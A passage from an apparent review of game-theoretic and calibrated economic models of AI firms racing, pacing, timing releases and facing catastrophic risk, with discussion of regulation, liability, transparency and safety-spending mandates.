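1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L).

The 2.4 is the discount rate plus the hazard, minus the growth of the sprinter's profits while its rival is still pacing. The 2.9 is calculated the same way for when both firms are racing. Pacing is worth 0.40, and sprinting is worth the same when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so the longest lag L that sustains pacing is 0.61 time units. A firm that sprints for that long builds a lead of 0.30, which makes its profits 36 percent higher than in a level race.

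With a time unit of ten years, pacing can survive a lag of up to about six years, which would cover ordinary delays between training and release. This limit depends heavily on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.6, just above the lower cutoff, it falls to 0.09 units, or less than eleven months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of any length, because racing alone is too dangerous even if the rival never responds.

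When the lag is too long, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would gain by sprinting in secret. A regulator could restore the stag hunt without a fine by making internal progress visible sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could do this. A small penalty might also be enough. In the example, a secret sprint is never worth more than 0.417, however long the lag, so a penalty of a little over 4 percent of the firm's value would deter it if the penalty were sure to be imposed.

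In this version of the model, a capability produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. A system that escaped control during training or internal use would create danger earlier, while the rival and the public knew nothing. The sprinter would face the hazard before earning anything from the new capability, so a secret sprint would be less attractive than the formula implies, but more dangerous for everyone else if it happened.

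### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier companion paper, studies a race with no moving safety threshold, in which each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. The hazard depends on the frontier and disappears once both firms have stopped, although they keep the profits from what they have already built.

If firms can immediately see when a rival stops, they do not race forever, as long as the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from advancing. Suppose the hazard grows with capability and profits take the same form as before. Once the hazard reaches α, a firm will stop if its rival has stopped. Either firm can therefore stop at that point knowing that the other will follow. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, since each one that stops can count on the others to stop in turn.

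Good information prevents an endless race here, but the firms still take more risk than in the joint-profit benchmark. If both advance together, their profits grow at only α − β, so they would maximise their combined profit by stopping when the hazard reaches that level. With α = 2 and β = 1, that means stopping at a hazard of 1, but they carry on until it is 2.

Next, the authors suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime, and its rival's progress keeps the danger alive. With a constant hazard λ greater than α, racing forever is an equilibrium if the rate at which news arrives is below

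rα/(λ − α + β).

In the paper's example, r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so the critical rate is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 time units. The delay can be longer when the technology is more dangerous, because an endless race is then worth less compared with stopping. When news travels fast, firms overshoot the stopping point by at most an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

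Faster news can make things worse if a firm also fears that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Suppose two rational firms plan to stop at the same moment. Each is tempted to carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what it loses by waiting. Faster news also makes it more attractive to stop first in the hope that the rival will follow, but only when the news is fast enough.

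Using the same illustration, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that think a rival has about a one in twelve chance of being rational (odds of 0.09 to 1). If news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average, rational firms can stop together immediately, though racing to ruin is also an equilibrium. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in ruin. Below about 0.56 units, stopping first can be worthwhile and restraint becomes possible again. Firms are willing to stop when a rival is so unlikely to be rational only because the hazard is ten times the discount rate, which makes endless racing almost worthless.

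This qualifies a regulator's case for transparency. In the pacing model, a shorter lag never makes cooperation harder, but the model assumes that firms have no doubts about each other's rationality. When trust is low, inspections that bring news somewhat faster could destroy an arrangement that depended on everyone stopping at once.

*Racing to Ruin* also questions whether greater danger leads to greater caution. If existing systems remained dangerous after development stopped, a firm that stopped would avoid only the additional risk from going further, so a severe but constant hazard would not stop the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of capability would even prolong the race, because firms would have less future profit to protect. In the pacing model, more danger favours restraint because safety work eventually catches up if a firm waits. The effect of greater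 danger therefore depends largely on whether safety work can make existing systems safe.

### Two firms that agree about the danger

The pacing model has only two firms. Its grim-trigger version allows their profits to differ, and each firm must then prefer joint pacing to a joint race. Whether pacing can last therefore depends on the firm with the most to gain from growth. A larger group would be more likely to include a firm that gains enough to prefer racing, and would have more internal projects to monitor. *Racing to Ruin* extends its stopping result to more firms only when each firm immediately sees the others stop.

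The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, AI companies do some of the safety research themselves. If that research raised a common threshold, each firm would share the benefit with its rival and have a reason to leave the work to others. Safety researchers may also need to study the newest systems. If so, a pause would slow the threshold as well as the frontier, and waiting would bring less safety than the model assumes. But the model also leaves out the cost of development, and slower development would save firms money.

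The firms also ignore any harm beyond their own lost profits. In the example, both firms prefer to race at a hazard of 0.4, but pacing would become sustainable if each treated a catastrophe as more than 25 percent worse than the loss of its own value. The low-risk result therefore depends on the assumption that firms care only about profit, at least for hazards close to the cutoff.

The assumption that both firms know the hazard may be the most important, since AI developers openly disagree about the danger. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other 0.4. Whatever its rival does, the optimist expects at least 0.417 from racing, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing, so it races. The pessimist cannot deter it by threatening to race too. Restraint then depends on the most optimistic firm, and evidence of danger that persuades only the others will not help.

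Firms may also disagree about where the threshold is. A firm may believe it is pacing while its rival thinks it has broken away. Under a grim trigger, this misunderstanding would start a permanent race. A published standard for what counts as safe could prevent such a mistake, even if breaking it carried no penalty.

When racing is also an equilibrium, even firms that agree on all this need a way to settle on pacing. The obvious way is an agreement, but an article in Lawfare warns that a detailed pact between competitors about when to release products might violate US antitrust law. In the middle range of risk, a government could help simply by permitting such an agreement or announcing a pace. Below the lower cutoff, neither would help, because the firms would not want to comply.

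## When to release: competition over deployment dates

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose how fast to develop AI. A firm with a working system must also choose when to release it. Waiting gives the firm more time to test and perhaps a chance to see what happens to a rival that releases first, but releasing early may win customers who later find it hard to leave. Choi and colleagues model this choice and find that competing firms may release too early or too late to maximize their combined profit.

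### An early release as an experiment

Two identical firms each have a technology that is unsafe with probability λ. Each can release it in period 1, or spend period 1 testing it and decide in period 2 whether to release it. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe product and pays L in liability for an unsafe one. If both firms release at the same time, they split the market equally and each gets half of these gains or losses.

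Releasing a product shows for certain whether it is safe, and its maker can withdraw an unsafe one after a single period. Testing detects an unsafe technology only with probability β, but it never raises a false alarm. If a firm releases a safe product in period 1 and its rival enters in period 2, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half. Choi and colleagues do not estimate the size of this advantage, but they attribute it to user data that improves the product, AI that helps its developer build the next version, and customers' switching costs.

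Even a firm with no rivals may release early to learn whether its product is safe. Suppose L = 1, the two periods count equally (as in all the examples from this model), and testing catches three quarters of unsafe technologies. Once λ exceeds 50 percent, an immediate release loses money on average in period 1. A monopolist would still release immediately at any λ up to 57 percent, because it would learn from the release whether to continue in period 2. A risky early release is therefore not enough to show that firms are racing.

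### Why similar technologies encourage a race

Now suppose testing is perfect, so the firms learn nothing extra from an early release. With λ = 0.55, a lone early release loses 0.10 in period 1 on average (0.45 − 0.55), and firms that maximised their combined profit would wait. The table shows one firm's expected earnings over both periods if k = 0.8. In the first row, whether one technology is safe is independent of whether the other is. In the second, either both are safe or both are unsafe.

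| Technologies | Both wait | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.349 | 0.310 | 0.288 | 0.299 |
| Identical | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.090 | 0.175 |

When the firms' technologies are unrelated, the game is a stag hunt, in which each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival waits, a firm earns 0.349 by waiting and 0.310 by releasing early. If the rival releases early, the firm earns 0.299 by also releasing early and 0.288 by waiting. Both firms are worse off when both release early than when both wait, and Choi and colleagues call this worse outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. When the technologies are identical, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm releases early whatever it expects of its rival, and both earn 0.175 instead of the 0.225 they would earn if both waited.

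Similarity between the technologies matters because a head start helps only if both products are safe. If only one is safe, the other leaves the market and the maker of the safe product gets all the customers, regardless of when it entered. The probability that both are safe is 20 percent if the technologies are unrelated and 45 percent if they are identical. When both are safe, the head start is worth an extra 0.3 of the market, so its expected value is 0.061 for unrelated technologies and 0.135 for identical ones. Only the second figure exceeds the 0.10 that a firm loses by being the only one to release early.

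Fear of missing out arises because two firms that both release split the liability as well as the customers, which cuts each firm's cost of releasing early from 0.10 to 0.05. Splitting the liability makes sense for accidents that become more frequent with use, but not for a single catastrophe. If an unsafe product cost its maker the full 1 whatever its market share, two firms releasing together would each earn 0.024 with unrelated technologies and lose 0.10 with identical ones. Neither firm would then follow its rival into the market, although with identical technologies one would still release alone.

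Choi and colleagues argue that AI systems are becoming more alike because developers adapt many of them from the same few base models. They suggest supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reduce the first-mover advantage, and giving academic researchers more computing power to encourage different approaches. These aims could conflict, because if many firms build on the same open model, none has much of a head start but their products share its flaws.

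### Waiting for a rival to go first

The opposite problem arises when testing is unreliable and firms can learn from a rival's release. Suppose the technologies are identical, λ is 0.63 and testing catches three quarters of unsafe technologies. If both firms release early, each earns 0.055, and if both wait, each earns 0.047. But a firm that waits while its rival releases earns 0.074, because it learns from the release whether its own product is safe. The rival, which takes the risk, earns only 0.036. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so neither releases early, although both would gain if both did.

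A firm may wait even when it learns nothing about its own technology from its rival's release. If the rival's product proves unsafe and leaves the market, the firm that waited may have all the customers to itself. This reason to wait is strongest when the first-mover advantage is small.

Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry, but in the example entry is too low only from the firms' point of view. Waiting is better for society once the harm from an unsafe product exceeds about 1.04 times the benefit that a safe one brings to firms and consumers in a period. More generally, Choi and colleagues show that society is better off when neither firm releases early, provided the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally. When the risk is catastrophic, each firm's wish to let the other go first can therefore protect the public.

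### What happens as the risk rises

With L = 1, an early release is profitable in itself when λ is below 50 percent, so both firms release immediately whether they compete or coordinate. Above that level, Choi and colleagues find that if k is 0.8, races to the bottom can occur up to a risk of about 62 percent, and too little entry can occur from there to about 73 percent. At higher risks there is no distortion, because neither firm would release early even if they coordinated.

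As the risk rises, both firms' products are less likely to be safe, so a head start is worth less. A firm also has more to lose by releasing first and more to learn by waiting for its rival to release. At the highest risks, the expected loss from an early release exceeds the value of the information it would provide, even for coordinated firms.

Each range covers the risks at which a distortion is possible for some combination of test quality and technological similarity, so a particular pair of firms need not experience all three distortions. With identical technologies and tests that catch 85 percent of unsafe ones, the firms are certain to race at risks between 58 and 60 percent. Between 60 and 62 percent, they may race out of fear of missing out, and above 62 percent there is no distortion. If the tests catch only 75 percent, the firms never race, but too few release at risks between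 about 62.5 and 64 percent.

Better testing can therefore create a race even if the firms act as they did before. At a risk of 59 percent, both firms release early with either test. With the weaker test, early release also maximises their combined profit because they learn so much from it. With the better test, they would earn more if both waited, but neither wants to give up the head start.

Races are more common than the three ranges suggest, because in deriving them Choi and colleagues assume that firms settle on the better outcome whenever two are possible. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause a race even in the middle range. An appendix adds price competition, which lowers profits when both firms are in the market and, in the cases they examine, widens the conditions under which a race is certain.

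The risk levels in these examples are high only because an unsafe product costs its maker no more than one period's profit. If it cost 99 times one period's profit, an early release would lose money on average in period 1 at any risk above 1 percent. Choi and colleagues also derive a level of liability that would align the firms' joint incentives with society's, but the firms would still have a reason to pre-empt each other.

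### Deploying at a loss because a rival would

An unsafe product in this model hurts its maker and removes it from the market, which helps its rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe hurts both competitors equally and the game ends when one of them deploys AGI. The system is worth V, costs I to deploy and works safely with probability π. Otherwise each competitor loses D. If the system is safe, the one that deployed it (the leader) gets a share 1 − S of its value and the follower gets S. Their expected payoffs are:

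- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

When a competitor compares leading with the alternative, the expected loss from catastrophe cancels out, so leading is better if V exceeds the competitive threshold, I/[(1 − 2S)π].

A planner who adds the two payoffs together would deploy only if πV − 2(1 − π)D − I is positive, or V > [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. The leader breaks even at V = [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which lies between the competitive threshold and the planner's. In the "suicide region", which runs from the competitive threshold to this break-even value, competitors deploy at an expected loss because a rival would deploy if they did not.

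Suppose π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 100 and the winner takes everything (S = 0). The competitive threshold is 12.5, the leader breaks even at 37.5, and the planner's threshold is 62.5. If D doubles, the break-even value rises to 62.5 and the planner's threshold to 112.5, but the competitive threshold stays at 12.5, so the suicide region doubles in width.

The paper's planner counts only the two competitors' payoffs, so it corresponds to the joint-profit benchmark. If a catastrophe also caused the public a loss of 1,000, and the public gained nothing from success, the threshold for a social planner who counted everyone's payoffs would be 312.5.

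The paper assumes that the rival will deploy. The next table shows a competitor's payoff without this assumption, for three values of V. Each competitor gets zero if both wait and has an equal chance of being first if both try to deploy.

| Value V | Deploys alone | Rival deploys alone | Both try | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −10 | −20 | −15 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| 75 | 30 | −20 | 5 | 0 |

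The game is a stag hunt at 25, which is inside the suicide region, and a prisoner's dilemma at 50. At 75, deployment also raises the two firms' combined payoff. Confidence that the rival will wait could therefore prevent deployment in the suicide region. It could not do so between 37.5 and 62.5, because deployment there looks profitable to the firm even though it lowers the combined payoff.

The paper contrasts its result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. According to the paper, the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, while its own model describes a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether competitors can still expect restraint from each other.

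The suicide region can exist even if the follower gets some of the value. If the follower gets 20 percent in the example, the region moves from between 12.5 and 37.5 to between 20.8 and 46.9, and becomes slightly wider. It disappears only when the follower gets 40 percent, where all three thresholds coincide at 62.5. A larger expected catastrophe would bring the required share closer to half. However, the paper is about rival states and assumes that the loser would be dominated in every domain. A firm that comes second in a market may keep much more of the value than such a state would.

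The result depends more directly on the leader and the follower losing equally in a catastrophe. If the follower lost only half as much as the leader, the competitive threshold would rise from 12.5 to 25. If it lost nothing, the threshold would be 37.5 and the suicide region would disappear. Equal losses are plausible for human extinction, but less so for a severe accident that ruins one company's reputation and sends its customers to a rival.

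Differences in beliefs can also make the race worse. Suppose a firm thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. It believes that deploying first avoids an expected loss of 10, which covers the entire cost of deployment, so it would deploy a system of any positive value. In this case, a larger potential catastrophe makes the firm more eager to go first. If each firm believes it is the safer one, both will hurry to deploy.

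The paper concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise estimates of D. But a disaster could also make firms less confident that their own systems are safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the competitive threshold would double to 25, since the winner would be less likely to collect the prize. This effect is likely to be strongest when the firms' technologies are similar, because one firm's accident is then better evidence about the safety of the other's product.

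### Waiting for safer technology when behind

In the preemption model, safety improves with research time. If the chance of a safe system is 80 percent after a certain period, it is 96 percent after twice as long. A system worth 25 would then pass the planner's test. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when competitors will wait for such improvements.

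In one model, two states race to deploy a technology, and their knowledge of it grows at random. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is safe and certain to work. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

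A simplified example shows why a state that has fallen behind can be the more dangerous one. Suppose a state values winning at 0, a disaster at −1 and a rival's win at −e. If it deploys now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the rival wins. Deploying is therefore worth −0.1 − 0.5e. A laggard that is sure to lose if it waits gets −e from waiting, so it deploys if e is above 0.2. A state that is level with its rival, and has an even chance of reaching the safe technology first, gets −0.5e from waiting, so it waits whatever the value of e.

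A laggard with little chance of success is less dangerous. If its chance of winning by deploying now were 5 percent, it would deploy now only if e were above two thirds. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is safer than an unequal one when losing is very costly and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective. When either condition fails, the laggard holds back, and the danger may rise if it catches up. A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

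They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one of their examples, with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and both deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. Reducing the chance of disaster per attempt from 21 to 16 percent can therefore raise the overall risk, because both states then deploy the powerful version. Below about 17 percent, further safety improvements reduce the risk, since both are deploying that version anyway. The calculation uses the safest equilibrium in each case, so real competitors could do worse.

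Much of this reasoning could apply to firms, and Stafford and colleagues mention that technology companies face similar pressures. Their two main results still hold when a disaster mostly harms whoever deployed the technology, and also when there are more than two competitors. For a firm, e is how bad losing the race would be relative to a disaster. It would be high for a start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost, and lower for a company with other profitable businesses. On this account, the greatest danger would come from a capable firm that is behind and cannot survive losing.

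But a successful deployment in their model ends the competition permanently, and a product launch rarely does. A lagging firm can stay in the market, study its rival's product and release its own later. This gives the firm a reason to wait that the lagging state does not have, provided that the product's dangers appear soon enough after release for the firm to respond.

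## A calibrated model: how much competition adds to speed and risk

The models so far show when competition makes firms faster or less careful, but not by how much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calibrates a model of a race among three firms and compares the race with a common rule that binds them all. The racing firms complete in 18 months a stretch of AI development that would take 69 months under the rule. The probability of catastrophe during that stretch is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the rule. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent, and derives the other two figures from them and several further assumptions.

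### Compute, safety knowledge and a prize

Gan defines the takeoff period as starting when an AI automates the engineering side of AI research and ending when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent. Each firm chooses its capability share once, keeps it throughout the period, and uses the rest to serve customers.

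In the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the firms do. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of progress. A given amount of compute also produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, because AI systems help with the research. A firm that cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because a slower firm has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

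The hazard has two parts. One accrues for every month a system of a given capability is in use, and the other for every step up to a more capable system. Both grow with capability, so three quarters of the hazard in a full-speed race falls in the last three months. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts, and a year of it at the 5 percent share cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. With delay, firms therefore know more about safety when they reach dangerous systems, but they also spend more months at each level of danger.

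A firm that survives the period has a business worth B and a chance p of winning a prize worth Π. A catastrophe caused by any firm leaves every firm with nothing. Each firm maximises the probability of survival times the discounted value of B + pΠ. In the main case, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, with κ = 0.075. A firm one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

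### When a firm accepts another month

Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if every firm takes one month longer. Under a common rule, the extra month leaves each firm's chance of the prize unchanged, and the firm's only loss is a month's discounting at rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. A rule that maximises joint profit therefore keeps slowing the firms as long as V is at least r.

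A firm that slows down alone gains less and pays more. Only its own systems become safer, so with N firms the cumulative hazard falls by V/N. The firm still loses r to discounting, and it also loses ground in the contest. Its chance of winning falls by a proportion κ(N − 1)/N. If the prize is a share π of the industry's value, this lowers the firm's expected value by κ(N − 1)π/N. The firm accepts the month only if

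V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which is the same as V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three firms and π = 0.5, a firm that acts alone in delaying by a month loses 0.25 percent to discounting and 2.5 percent in lost chances of the prize, or 2.75 percent in total. Because the firm gets only a third of the reduction in hazard, V has to be three times that total, or about 8.3 percent a month. This is 33 times what the common rule requires. In the main case V rises with the research share, so firms that require a higher V settle at a faster speed.

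| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms, prize independent of arrival date | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two firms racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

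Under the common rule, firms nearly pause at first and then advance rapidly near the end. In the first three years, they cover only about 5 percent of the capability scale. By month 69 their stock of compute has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the compute they started with. The result therefore depends on the assumption that firms keep doubling their compute every six months for almost six years, even though their products hardly improve for much of that time. If the rule can delay them by only a year, the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

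Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given research share constant as he changes the number of firms, so the rows for two, four and five firms isolate the effect on incentives. The V that a racing firm requires rises from 5.0 percent with two firms to 10.6 percent with four. Firms then reach the upper limit of 95 percent research and leave no compute for customers. Real firms would be unlikely to do this, but the model's firms earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. The race is also very sensitive to κ, the strength of the contest. Doubling κ pushes three firms to the same limit, and halving it cuts their research share to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent.

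### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Unlike firms under a common rule, racing firms compete for the prize and ignore the part of the hazard that falls on their rivals. The next table shows results with and without each of these two differences. Each cell gives the V a firm needs before it accepts another month and the resulting probability of catastrophe.

| | Earlier arrival helps win the prize | Arrival date does not matter |
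|---|---|---|
| **Firm counts a third of the hazard it adds** | 8.25%; 75% | 0.75%; 12% |
| **Firm counts all of the hazard it adds** | 2.75%; 33% | 0.25%; 6% |

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability falls to 12 percent, so that step accounts for 91 percent of the drop. If he first makes firms count all the hazard they add, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the drop.

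The order matters because the two forces multiply. A firm that counts only a third of the hazard triples the weight of every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest. Either change alone therefore removes most of the danger, so whichever is made first accounts for most of the reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders, but no single figure is the true share. For a regulator, the table suggests that weakening the contest and making firms answer for the harm to others are partly substitutes.

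### One firm's restraint

If one of the three firms adopts the common rule's research share on its own, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring. Most of the drop comes from the restrained firm's own systems, since the probability would fall to 61 percent even if its rivals didn't respond. The rivals slow a little because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize, so it has less left to gain and more to lose.

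The restrained firm finishes about four years after its rivals. By Gan's formulas, its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent, and its expected value falls by about a fifth compared with the race.

A smaller cut might not slow the rivals at all. With three firms, the rivals slow down in response to a small cut if the prize is worth more than three times B, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main case, the prize is worth exactly three times B. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives more reason to expect rivals to follow a firm that commits to restraint, so the disagreement depends partly on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

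A common rule would more than triple each firm's expected value, so the firms have a selfish reason to want one, but each would gain by breaking it. If two firms comply and the third returns to 50 percent research, the third raises its own expected value by about 40 percent, even though the probability of catastrophe rises from 6 to 39 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But the firms in his model choose their speed only once, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge.

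### Publishing every finding

Gan finds one way to slow the firms without imposing a speed limit. If every firm publishes its capability findings immediately and all of them build on the same shared frontier, no firm can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because each firm's research moves everyone's frontier. A contribution that brings the shared arrival date forward by a third of a month raises the shared hazard by a third as much as a full month would. The firm weighs all of this hazard against r, as a common rule does, and the average research share falls to 0.06 percent.

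This is a stronger result than removing the prize, which leaves the firms at 0.33 percent. But it requires complete and immediate publication. A delay gives the publishing firm a head start, and any research it keeps private restores its reason to race. Firms would still gain from secrecy, so someone would have to enforce the rule. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. He models catastrophe as coming from systems that escape their developers' control, so the result leaves out the danger that published capabilities would help people who want to cause harm.

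The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, uses the same incentive more narrowly. It would require firms to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. A firm that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Regulators would then not have to decide which research counts as safety, which the group expects to be very difficult.

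### More safety without a speed limit

Mandatory safety spending lowers the risk in Gan's model, but the firms offset part of the gain by racing faster. Safety knowledge reduces the risk that another month of delay would avoid, so the firms have less reason to slow down. When Gan raises the share of compute that every firm puts into safety from 5 to 10 percent, the share they put into research rises from 50 to 59 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. At a safety share of 25 percent, the firms put all their remaining compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53.6 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

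More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced 25 percent more protection and the firms kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. Because the firms speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because it does not limit how fast each firm moves. Its audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work, but the model does not include auditors, so it cannot be used to estimate how well they would do this. An auditor with the power to stop a training run would also limit speed, unlike the model's safety mandates.

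The fixed safety share is a weak point in this argument. Customers' compute has no value in the firms' payoffs, so a firm free to choose would move all of it into safety research. Gan acknowledges this and says that the restriction affects the results. The model therefore assumes that competing firms spend little on safety research, without explaining why they would, and calculates how fast they would then go.

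### What the calibration can show

The main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the example, which has three leading companies, hypothetical risk assessors estimate that the takeoff period would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict risk limits could reduce that chance to about 40 percent. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

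Gan turns the 40 percent into a measure of how well safety research works by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve it. This assumption matters because delay is worthwhile in the model only for the knowledge gained during it. If safety research produced no protection, even a common rule would not slow the firms. If it were three quarters as productive as assumed, three racing firms would already go to the 95 percent limit. Gan (2026) says in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

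Gan also infers the strength of the contest, κ. He assumes that racing firms put half of their compute into research and then finds the κ that makes this their best choice. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the 8.25 percent, so he attributes the rest to the contest. That remainder would also include any other reason for speed, such as revenue from better products, pressure from investors, or a belief that the danger is well below 75 percent. The fit determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of industry value, so Gan has to assume one to get the other.

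A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares the assumed 50 percent with spending data. Estimates put research and development at about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and about 60 percent of Anthropic's. Anthropic's own accounts imply that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, although the remainder covers free users and internal use as well as research. The assumption is therefore plausible, or somewhat low. The figures do not show why firms spend this much on research, so they cannot confirm that the contest drives this spending.

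The contest explains less of the gap when the assumed danger is lower. At a full-speed probability of 25 percent, it accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. Below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would lead firms to put more than half of their compute into research. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe in surveys are 5 to 10 percent, though he expects the probability to be higher once a fast takeoff is under way. By the same calculation, below about 4 percent, even a common rule that maximised joint profit would let firms put more than half of their compute into research. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a risk that most people would find alarming can be too small to slow the firms.

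The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into less time, which makes each month at a given level more dangerous and hurrying through that level more attractive. This gap is serious because the published forecasts Gan cites put the median length between 9 and 18 months. If he keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, firms facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the 95 percent limit, so the failed fit doesn't imply that short takeoffs would be calmer.

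The paper is a preprint by a single economist, Gan, who reports that he used Anthropic's Claude for the algebra, code and editing, and that he checked all of its output. His numerical tests confirm that no firm gains by leaving the reported equilibria, but they do not rule out other equilibria. The condition for accepting a month's delay is easy to check by hand, but the percentages depend on the code and, even more, on the inputs.

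### Adding customers and a foreign rival

The common rule in the race model leaves out what customers lose when better AI arrives four years later, but the companion paper on compute counts those losses for a single firm whose regulator limits them. If the regulator lets customers lose services worth at most about two months of normal use, a constant rule can raise the safety share to about 15 percent and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the safety work early in the takeoff period lowers the probability to 51 percent, and neither rule slows capability research.

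With a limit six times as high, the best rules that Gan tests reduce the probability to between 14.5 and 21 percent, with delays of only three to five months. The 69-month result therefore depends heavily on the fixed 5 percent safety share, which means that only more time can add protection. But this firm has no rivals and obeys the regulator, whereas firms in the race model respond to more safety by speeding up.

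A foreign rival weakens the case for the near-pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a follower country that starts six months behind, copies much of the leader's progress and learns about safety half as fast. If both countries race, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leading country imposes the 0.06 percent research share on its firms, the follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. The lowest share that keeps the lead is 0.85 percent, which leaves a 72 percent risk of catastrophe. The best share is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent risk, more than half of it from the follower.

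These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes the takeoff period. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until it finishes too, the best share leaves a global risk of 83 percent, compared with 99 percent in a race.

Some domestic rules increase global risk. A ceiling on monthly hazard reduces the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but when the follower is racing, it raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mainly at the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. A fixed split of 5 percent research and 25 percent safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global probability to 41 percent.

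The AI Futures Project prefers risk limits to fixed shares because risk limits slow development late, when it expects extra time to be most valuable. But it would relax the limit if China sped up, whereas the ceiling in Gan's calculation stays the same whatever the follower does.

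## What a regulator concerned with social welfare would choose

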